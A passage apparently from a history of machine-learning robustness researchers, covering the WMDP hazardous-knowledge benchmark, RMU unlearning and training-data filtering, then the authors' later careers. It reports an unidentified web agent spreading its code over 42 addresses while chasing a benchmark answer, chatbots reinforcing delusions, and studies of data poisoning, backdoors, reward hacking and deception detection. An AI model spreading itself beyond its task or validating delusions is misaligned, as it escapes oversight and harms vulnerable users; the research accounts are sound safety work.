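WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, and about 1,240 of them concern finding software weaknesses and preparing to exploit them. The chemistry questions cover steps from obtaining materials to deployment, though the largest group (127) covers general knowledge.

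A public test of hazardous knowledge can easily defeat its purpose, because a question about how to build a weapon, published with its answer, is part of the instructions. WMDP, written by academics and technical consultants, therefore estimates whether a model has dangerous knowledge by testing what lies close to it, such as the background to a technique. One biology question is about which viral vector (a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells) works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is ordinary knowledge in gene therapy.

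The team then removed anything that still seemed too revealing:

1. Experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped every one.
2. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, since most of the concerns were about those subjects.
3. With help from outside lawyers, the team checked the set against US export controls.

In this process, the team removed 122 sensitive questions from the biology set and kept them private to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for them. Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, scored about the same on both sets, before and after the team removed its hazardous knowledge. That is encouraging, but the check covers only one model, and with 122 questions the margin of error is eight or nine points either way. Both sets are also multiple-choice, so comparing them can't show whether either predicts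 what a person could do with the model's help.

A common objection is that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is getting equipment and materials, not knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove those obstacles, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats adds to the risk even while the obstacles remain. These are reasonable grounds for measuring knowledge, though they don't show how much of the risk comes from it.

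The test also has a more ordinary flaw, in that some answers can be guessed without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed every question that three language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. Hendrycks's group had designed ImageNet-A and MMLU to avoid this kind of shortcut.

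### How the removal method works

Unlearning means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. The WMDP team's method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), adjusts the finished model, which avoids retraining it without the unwanted text. Such retraining is very expensive for a large model.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. RMU disturbs the activations on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

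L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖A_new(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖A_new(t) − A_old(t)‖² over tokens t in ordinary text

A_old(t) and A_new(t) are the activations of the original model and the model being changed, both at one chosen layer. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, c sets the target size of the disturbed activations, and α sets how strongly to preserve activations on ordinary text.

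Suppose activations had only two numbers, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 10. The target for every hazardous token would be (6, 8). A token with activations of (1, 2) would add 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss, and training would push it towards (6, 8) regardless of the token's meaning. An ordinary token that drifted from (2, 1) to (3, 1) would add only 1 to the retain loss, but the team multiplied that loss by an α of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so the drift would add 1,200 to the total loss. Later layers cannot properly process the oversized activations from hazardous text, but they process ordinary text almost as before. The team changed weights in only three layers.

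The first version of the method, CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that the effect came from making the activations larger, so the team switched to a random direction and renamed the method.

RMU never trains on the WMDP questions. For biology, its hazardous text is research papers, including those the experts used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, the team collected passages from GitHub and kept those that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive detail. The ordinary text comes from Wikipedia. The shared source papers make the biology test fairly close to the training data, so a good result on WMDP is weaker evidence that RMU also removes hazardous knowledge found elsewhere.

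### What RMU removed

The results below are for Zephyr-7B and a larger open model, Yi-34B. Random guessing gets 25% on every row.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
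| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

Biology and cybersecurity scores fell almost to chance, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by one or two points. None of the three earlier unlearning methods the team tried on Zephyr-7B came close to these results. The one that removed the most biology knowledge still left 43.8% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and cut MMLU to 51.2%. The team didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because it wasn't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

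The method was much less precise on subjects close to its target. After RMU, Yi-34B did slightly worse than chance on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory and harmless. In a separate experiment, the team made Zephyr-7B unlearn law, and its accuracy on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. After RMU, both models also scored well below the 46% that anyone can get on WMDP biology by always choosing the longest answer. RMU therefore seems to disrupt how a model handles questions on the subject as well as its knowledge of the facts.

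Removing virology knowledge from a model would make it much less useful to a hospital or a vaccine laboratory, so Li and colleagues propose giving approved users the original model and everyone else the treated one. They think unlearning suits biology better than cybersecurity, because defenders need most of the same cybersecurity knowledge as attackers, whereas a model can lose the history of weapons programmes without becoming much less useful for medicine. They limit their claims to models that a company keeps on its own servers and say that the method doesn't address the risk from models whose weights anyone can download.

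The main criticism of unlearning is that later work recovered much of the knowledge it had appeared to remove. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) concludes that the usual tests may overstate how well unlearning works.

Researchers still use WMDP to compare unlearning methods. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, count it among three common benchmarks and run it on Zephyr-7B. Their method adapts the "model soups" that Wortsman, Schmidt and others developed from their robustness work. It averages the weights of the original model and several unlearned versions, which finds good settings two to three times as efficiently as repeated tuning. Instead of removing the knowledge, *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to keep it but refuse to use it without a special marker that only the company running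 the model can add.

### Policy, private tests and a growing risk

The abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark* (ICML 2024) begins with the White House executive order on AI of October 2023, which had highlighted the risk that language models could help people develop biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Governments and the main AI companies were building tests for this risk, but the tests were private and covered only a few scenarios. Outside researchers therefore had no shared way to tell whether a safeguard worked, which was one reason the team built WMDP. The team also hoped that regulators would use it as a first screen and have biosecurity experts examine high-scoring models more closely.

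President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The abstract of the paper's November 2026 version begins with the White House's AI Action Plan instead, but the argument that follows is much the same. Government demand probably gave the project an audience and made it timely, but the concern behind it was older. In an appendix, the team says the work aims to reduce existential risk, since the spread of biological weapons could lead to a catastrophic pandemic. Hendrycks had given existential risk as his reason for entering the field long before the order.

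The team's other reason was that better models have more hazardous knowledge. GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2024 comparison, scored 82.2% on WMDP biology, compared with 75.3% for Yi-34B and 63.7% for Zephyr-7B. The three models ranked in the same order on MMLU.

This is why WMDP scores correlate negatively with capability in *Safetywashing*, the group's study of which safety tests simply track general ability. Ren and colleagues reversed the scale, so a model scores higher for answering fewer questions correctly. Subtracting each accuracy from 100 gives GPT-4 a score of 17.8 on biology, Yi-34B 24.7 and Zephyr-7B 36.3, the reverse of their order on MMLU. Across the models in the study, the correlation with general ability was −87.5% for biology, −86.0% for cybersecurity and −81.1% for chemistry.

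The correlations are negative only because the scale is reversed. With ordinary scoring, WMDP biology would have a correlation of 87.5%, higher than that of ETHICS, the group's test of moral judgement. Reversing the scale is still justified, because what matters is whether a developer can improve the safety score just by training a better model. Training a better model raises the ETHICS score but lowers the reversed WMDP score. The reversed score is meaningless alone, since a model that knows nothing would look very safe, so it has to be reported with a test of general knowledge, as it is in the RMU experiments.

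### Harder tests of practical skill

WMDP mostly tests facts, many of them from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do well by remembering these facts without understanding them, and that multiple-choice questions don't show whether it would give an attacker useful help. GPT-4 also scored 82%, which left little room for better models to score higher.

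The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, is harder and more practical. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta. The questions are about working out why a virology experiment has gone wrong, a skill people usually learn by working in a lab. A companion, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high priorities. Like WMDP, the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

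Both tests require the test-taker to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. With five statements, a random guesser has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding, so shortcuts help much less than they do on WMDP.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a language model from November 2026. It gives results for the 107 of the virology test's 279 questions that don't need a picture. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models. Meta's coding model roughly matched human experts on the virology and human pathogen tests, and other open models did as well or better.

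Some models therefore do about as well as specialists, or better, on questions about practical laboratory problems. This is stronger evidence of risk than a high WMDP score, but it does not show that a novice with such a model could do the work. The Beam report says that the virology test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

### Keeping the text out of the training data

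If removing knowledge from a finished model doesn't last, a developer can try to stop the model from learning it. This means filtering hazardous text out of the training data, a form of the data curation that Schmidt's group had developed for a different purpose. The two lines of work met in *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. O'Brien and colleagues took their main training data from DCLM, the text dataset from Schmidt's group, and built the filter from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers. The full filter has two stages:

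1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents in the WMDP collection. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, which clears about 92% of them cheaply.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and discards those it judges hazardous.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that were identical except for the filtering. A stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the key terms flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

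When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance on hazardous biology. Their performance on subjects outside biology did not measurably drop. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

To save computing power, the team trained its unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on WMDP biology, barely above the 46% earned by always choosing the longest answer. The results on questions that such shortcuts can't answer therefore matter more. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. The team tried adding false biology to the training data as a further obstacle, but this did not help and often raised the models' scores.

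Alec Radford, first author on the CLIP paper, has also worked on filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. When a long article contains only one dangerous paragraph, a document filter must either keep that paragraph or lose the whole article. Their method keeps the article but stops the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens. A stricter version also replaces those tokens with a blank marker.

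The models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the stricter token filter. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is promising for larger models, but it is uncertain whether the trend continues or whether weapons knowledge behaves like medical knowledge.

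Filtering applies Radford's 2021 argument for broad training data in reverse, by making a chosen subject unfamiliar to the model.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also uses medicine as its test case, adds a step to data filtering. During training on the filtered data, it repeatedly adjusts the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one protected by filtering alone.

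### Filtering at AI companies

Companies have started to filter too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. The team included Anjali Gopal, one of the WMDP authors. Filtering cut the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved their useful abilities. That reduction is much smaller than the fall to chance in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests and models differ, so the figures do not show which filter is better.

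OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested still scored above the human average of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. OpenAI ran this test with web browsing, so the scores don't isolate what the models learned in training. Judging the filter would require an unfiltered version for comparison, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

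Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that most academic groups can't afford such experiments, and that companies easily could but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. The DCLM team had complained about the same secrecy while trying to make models more capable.

Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, use the same safeguard. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had measured how hard this protection is to undo in such models.

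Anthropic, which is testing an alternative to filtering called GRAM but has not used it in any Claude model, warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. The damage RMU did to introductory virology suggests the concern is real, although *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering can at least spare subjects outside biology.

The other objection is political. *Position* (2026) argues that a filter able to remove weapons knowledge could also remove a historical event or an unwelcome opinion. It adds that anyone who filters or alters a public dataset affects every model that other developers later train on it, perhaps without those developers knowing. Publishing the filter and a record of what it removed would make such changes easier to detect, but a complete record of removed hazardous text would reveal the material the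 filter was meant to keep out.

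## Where the other authors of the founding papers went

Schmidt and Hendrycks made the best-known moves, but the papers that introduced ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and effective robustness have 21 authors in total. Several of the others joined Schmidt's work on data or Hendrycks's work on safety. Others took up subjects as different as driving software and pure mathematics, and five are hard to trace.

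### Jacob Steinhardt

Steinhardt, who had worked on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the MIT correction to ImageNetV2, kept publishing with Hendrycks for some time. ML Anthology's index of his papers, *Steinhardt, Jacob*, lists several joint ones from 2022, including a test of whether neural networks can forecast world events. By then he was also writing about the broader problem of how far anyone can use today's models to predict future ones.

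Steinhardt (2021) first raised the risks of emergence in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a reply to the long 2021 report that gave foundation models their name. He praised the report for identifying emergence as a main theme but thought it had not followed the idea to its conclusion. Emergence is a change in kind that comes from a change in amount. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction.

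Steinhardt (2022) gave examples from machine learning in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*. The GPT-3 models' scores on a translation test rose from about 5 to 25 as model size increased from 100 million to 400 million parameters, though OpenAI had not trained any of them specifically to translate. In another experiment, a network learned to solve every small mathematical puzzle in its training set within 1,000 steps but failed almost every new one. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose sharply only after about 100,000 steps.

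Most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending trends. Steinhardt pointed out that surprises are becoming more frequent, so anyone who extends that trend should expect other trends to break. By his count, cheap storage changed the field around 1995 and faster hardware around 2015, while his two newest examples came in 2020 and 2021. He admitted that his list probably suffered from selection bias and recency bias. Robustness research had just had such a surprise. The line that Taori's team fitted held for 78 standard models, but CLIP then landed well above it.

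Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L symbols are right. If the symbols are independent, then:

chance of a correct answer = pᴸ

With ten symbols, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from 11% to 60%. The model improved smoothly but the score jumped, which is a good reason to doubt that something abrupt happened inside the model. It is less reassuring about risk, because for someone who needs the whole answer, the tool still goes from nearly always failing to usually working.

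Steinhardt also checked how well people could predict progress. In August 2021 his group set up a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, were tests that he had helped build. These were the results for June 30, 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
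| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (adversarial robustness on small pictures) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The forecasters had not expected MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly fast. In *AI Forecasting*, his review a year later, he wrote that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. He had started to register his own forecasts.

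Robustness was the only benchmark that fell short. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. A four-point shortfall on one test is weak evidence, but it is consistent with *Safetywashing*, in which Hendrycks's group found two years later that robustness to computed attacks did not rise with general ability.

### Transluce

In October 2024 Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for studying AI models. Steinhardt runs it while remaining an associate professor at Berkeley, according to his profile for SCAI, a conference in Singapore (*Jacob STEINHARDT*).

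The founders' letter, *Introducing Transluce* (2024), gives two reasons for the project. Models are too large and complicated for people to inspect by hand, so Transluce trains AI agents to do much of the inspecting. Companies also "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", because they have products to sell. The letter adds that even experts cannot reliably predict what a model will do once people use it. Steinhardt had the same concern in 2022, though the letter does not mention his essays.

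Jacob Steinhardt's own papers moved in the same direction. The 2025 and 2026 papers on his dblp page are largely about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. One traces how individual neurons in CLIP affect its output.

Transluce's largest published evaluation deals with chatbots and mental health. In August 2026 Transluce reported on 77 versions of models from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. The study worked as follows:

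1. The team wrote 157 simulated users, many of them difficult cases, with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.
2. A program played these users in more than 50,000 conversations with the models, averaging about 20 messages each.
3. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which the team had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in 2% to 36%, and almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. They were less reliable when a user presented the matter as a task. Some still helped with creative writing when the details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide.

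As with the retina classifiers in Thailand, the study's laboratory test may not match conditions in use. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations, which the team used to make the simulated users more realistic. The team could reach the older models only through the developer interface, while most of the public had used them in apps with other safeguards, so the drop from 69–82% may overstate or understate the change users experienced. The team could test newer models both ways, and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from banners pointing to sources of help.

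Transluce was founded on the view that companies should not judge themselves, but it has a conflict of interest of its own. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Publishing the figures lets readers take the conflict into account but does not remove it.

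Transluce is also working more closely with AI companies. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

Some of Transluce's work concerns agents already operating on the web. Its *Research* page includes an October 2026 report by a volunteer on an unidentified agent that spread its code over 42 web addresses on public services. The agent was trying to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to measure what models know. The question was about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner.

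### Nicholas Carlini

Carlini co-wrote both the effective-robustness study and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 roadmap from Hendrycks's group, but his main subject has always been security. On his homepage, he says most of his work develops attacks that demonstrate the security and privacy risks of machine learning. In 2018 he and two colleagues showed that most defences against adversarial examples presented at one leading conference that year did not work. He changed subject less than almost anyone else on the four papers, though he had more systems to attack once large models arrived.

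One of his subjects is memorization. In 2021 he and ten co-authors recovered hundreds of pieces of training text, including personal information, from OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Researchers had known for years that this was mathematically possible, and the paper showed that it happens in practice. Memorization also matters for tests such as MMLU, because a model may have memorized the questions.

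In 2021, Carlini and Andreas Terzis studied data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. They found that an attacker who controls 0.01% of the training data for a CLIP-type model, such as 300 image-caption pairs out of three million, can plant a hidden flaw in the model. In later work, Carlini and others showed that the threat was practical, because they could have controlled 0.01% of several popular image datasets, including LAION-400M, where 0.01% is about 40,000 pairs.

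The broad data Radford argued for also carries a risk, because strangers can contribute to a huge and mostly unchecked training set. Larger language models do not seem to be less vulnerable. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple flaw in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The schedule for Schmidt's Stanford course on training data listed a lecture by Carlini on data security in March 2026.

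In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains why he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years at Google. He believes that machine learning security research should be open by default, and that papers should state results without public-relations polish or legal hedging. He writes that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs, and that getting papers approved had become much harder. He had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He praises his colleagues and immediate managers, and keeps the details of his complaints private.

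He considered founding a security non-profit, and had possible funders for it, and briefly considered a university post. He preferred Anthropic mainly because someone inside a company that trains large models can influence their design before release. He also thought that he was better at technical work than at advising others, and that a company job would be easier to leave than a non-profit or a faculty post.

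Carlini acknowledges that moving from one AI company to another because of secrecy looks odd. He answers that Anthropic keeps its methods for building better models private but treats safety as research to be published. He reached this view after more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff, and he admits that he received assurances other people might not get. He adds that nobody should trust a company completely. His account of his reasons is one of the fullest in this history, and distribution shift is not among them.

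Carlini had committed to only one year. In June 2026, after that year was up, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, relayed a report that Carlini and two Anthropic managers were meeting the US Commerce Department during a dispute over export controls on the company's models. Earlier in 2026, in a conference talk called *Black-hat LLMs*, Carlini, who had spent years attacking models, described using Claude to find serious flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He had hundreds more possible bugs that he had not had time to check.

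### Saurav Kadavath

Kadavath was at Berkeley when he worked on ImageNet-R, and he later helped Hendrycks's group build the MATH test. He then joined Anthropic, where he was first author of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The paper's stated aim was honesty, since a model can tell people how far to trust an answer only if it can judge its own knowledge.

The study first looked at calibration. A common way to measure how far a model's confidence misses its accuracy is to sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

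calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 5 points.

Anthropic's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the options appeared in a clear format. Calibration improved with model size, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it considerably worse.

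Kadavath and colleagues then tried two kinds of self-assessment. In the first, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. The model judged better when it could also see several other answers it had given to the same question. In the second, the team trained a model to predict, before answering, the probability that it would get a question right. For example, if it had answered a question correctly in 20 of 30 attempts, the right prediction would be 67%.

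The second method had trouble with distribution shift, a problem familiar to an ImageNet-R author. A model that learned to predict its own success on trivia questions could still partly predict which questions it would get right in other areas, such as arithmetic and programming, but its probabilities there were often wrong.

Later work has both supported and qualified the 2022 result. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that calibration error on part of MMLU rose from 0.7 points to 7.4 after the model was trained to be an assistant. Kadavath's team had seen a similar effect but could mostly correct it by adjusting a single number. Early models were far more overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because its organisers had picked questions that models got wrong.

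In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers found part of the mechanism that controls whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. The model declined by default, but internal signals that the name was familiar switched this default off. If the name was familiar but the model lacked the facts, it could invent them. So models carry some information about which facts they have learned, but they don't always use it well.

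Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, put part of the blame on tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they point out that most exams give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. They suggest taking t/(1 − t) points off for each wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

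from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure should say nothing. MMLU has no such penalty. Humanity's Last Exam has none either, though its organisers do report calibration alongside accuracy.

### Recht, Dietterich and Gilmer

Some of the most senior authors moved into neither data research nor safety. Benjamin Recht, who had led the ImageNetV2 group with Schmidt, turned to writing about how people use statistics and prediction. He and Moritz Hardt wrote a textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, and Schmidt uses its chapter on datasets for the history in one of his Stanford lectures. In *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* (2024), Recht attributes the progress of machine learning to shared data, shared code and open competition on public scores. That view is consistent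 with ImageNetV2, which found that a decade of competition on the same test images had done much less harm than textbooks warned. His 2026 book, *The Irrational Decision*, criticises treating every choice as a quantity for a computer to maximise.

Thomas Dietterich, Hendrycks's co-author on ImageNet-C, stayed close to the original problem. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), he and Alexander Guyer asked how image classifiers detect objects of a kind absent from their training data. They concluded that the best methods detect the absence of features the network has learned, rather than the presence of new ones. Such a system could overlook an unfamiliar object next to a familiar one.

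Dietterich has also publicly criticized language models. In a 2023 talk, *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*, he argued that they combine language skills and factual knowledge in one network, which makes the facts hard to check or update. He proposed building systems that separate the two, whereas Schmidt tries to make models more reliable by improving their training data.

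Justin Gilmer of Google, a co-author of ImageNet-R, had criticized his own field in 2018, when he and others argued that research on adversarial examples concentrated on changes too small to see, although real attackers seldom need to be so subtle. He later studied why large networks become unstable during training. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), which he wrote with WiSE-FT co-author Mitchell Wortsman and others, showed that researchers can reproduce some of these failures in small models, which take less compute to train.

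Gilmer's best-known result is in mathematics rather than AI. A family of sets is "union-closed" if merging any two of its sets gives a set that is also in the family. According to a 1979 conjecture, some element of any such family must belong to at least half of its sets. In November 2022, Gilmer, who had left mathematics after his doctorate, proved that some element must belong to at least 1% of them. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed share.

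His argument uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Pick two sets, A and B, at random from the family. Their union is also in the family, so it can't be more unpredictable than a random pick from the whole family:

H(A ∪ B) ≤ H(A)

But if every element were in fewer than 1% of the sets, merging two of the sets would give a more unpredictable result, which is a contradiction. Other mathematicians soon raised the 1% to about 38%.

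### All 21 authors

Dawn Song has continued to work on AI security. Her work includes *CyberGym* (2025), which tests AI agents on more than 1,500 known flaws in real software. Norman Mu, with Hendrycks and others, wrote *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), which tests whether a language model follows instructions, such as keeping a password secret, when a user tries to get it to break them. Tyler Zhu went into computer vision and co-wrote *Unifying Specialized Visual Encoders for Video Language Models* (2025), on models that answer questions about videos.

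Rebecca Roelofs kept testing robustness, but on driving software. For *CausalAgents* (2022), she and her colleagues created a synthetic shift, as in earlier robustness research, by deleting from recorded traffic scenes the cars and pedestrians that had no effect on the driver. The deletions should hardly have changed the models' predictions of where others would move, but the models' errors changed by 25% to 38%.

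The table puts each author in one group, according to their main traceable work after 2021.

| Author | Main work after 2021 | Group | Dated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig Schmidt | Training datasets | Training data | Raoof and colleagues, 2026 |
| Vaishaal Shankar | Text data for language models | Training data | Stanford, January 2026 |
| Achal Dave | Text and reasoning data | Training data | Guha and colleagues, 2025 |
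| Rohan Taori | Instruction data | Training data | *Alpaca*, 2023 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Safety research, exams | Safety | Phan and colleagues, 2025 |
| Steven Basart | Safety measurement, hazardous knowledge | Safety | Ren and colleagues, 2024 |
| Nicholas Carlini | Security of models and data | Safety | Willison, June 2026 |
| Saurav Kadavath | Models' knowledge of their own limits | Safety | *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022 |
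| Norman Mu | Rule-following under pressure | Safety | *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, 2023 |
| Dawn Song | Security of AI and agents | Safety | *CyberGym*, 2025 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Independent testing and interpretability | Evaluations | Transluce, November 2026 |
| Justin Gilmer | Stable training of large networks | General capability | *Small-scale proxies*, 2023 |
| Tyler Zhu | Video-language models | General capability | *Unifying Specialized Visual Encoders*, 2025 |
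| Benjamin Recht | Books and essays on prediction | Elsewhere | *The Irrational Decision*, 2026 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Detecting unfamiliar objects | Elsewhere | *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, 2022 |
| Rebecca Roelofs | Robustness of driving software | Elsewhere | *CausalAgents*, 2022 |
| Evan Dorundo | Not traced (Google in 2020) | Unknown | None |
| Frank Wang | Not traced (Google in 2020) | Unknown | None |
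| Rahul Desai | Not traced (Berkeley in 2020) | Unknown | None |
| Mike Guo | Not traced (Berkeley in 2020) | Unknown | None |
| Samyak Parajuli | Not traced (Berkeley in 2020) | Unknown | None |

That makes six in safety, four in training data, two in general capability work, one in evaluations, three elsewhere and five unknown. Some labels are debatable. Hendrycks could count under evaluations because of his exams, and Steinhardt could count under safety.

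Eleven of the 16 traceable authors, or 69%, went into data, safety or evaluations. The share of all 21 is between 52% and 76%, depending on how many of the five untraced authors did the same. It is probably nearer 52%, because people who leave research for ordinary engineering jobs publish little and are harder to find. The five untraced authors all worked on ImageNet-R, the paper with by far the most authors.

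The two sides of the 2020 dispute also moved toward different subjects. All four people in training data had worked on the effective-robustness study. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R had nine traceable authors, none of whom made training data their main subject and five of whom went into safety. Carlini is the only member of the effective-robustness team in the safety group, and he had been a security researcher all along. But Schmidt and Dave from the data group and Carlini and Kadavath from the safety group have all worked at Anthropic.

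## Researchers who stayed with distribution shift

Of the 21 people who wrote the founding papers, only Thomas Dietterich and Rebecca Roelofs stayed close to distribution shift. Other researchers stayed too, and on the whole their results don't support the idea that large-scale pretraining left nothing to study. Pretraining helped most with kinds of data that are common on the web, and much less with kinds that are rare there, such as hospital slides.

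One of the main groups is in Tübingen, Germany, centered on Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen and Wieland Brendel of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The group took up a question left open by the 2020 dispute, which was whether broad training data makes a model robust or the model has simply seen similar images during training. Because LAION's datasets are open, the group could examine and change the training data.

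### Removing lookalikes from CLIP's training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for near-duplicates of test images. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet Sketch had one there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, recognising up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate and about 35% of those with no close counterpart.

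To find out how much the lookalikes mattered, the team deleted them and trained CLIP again:

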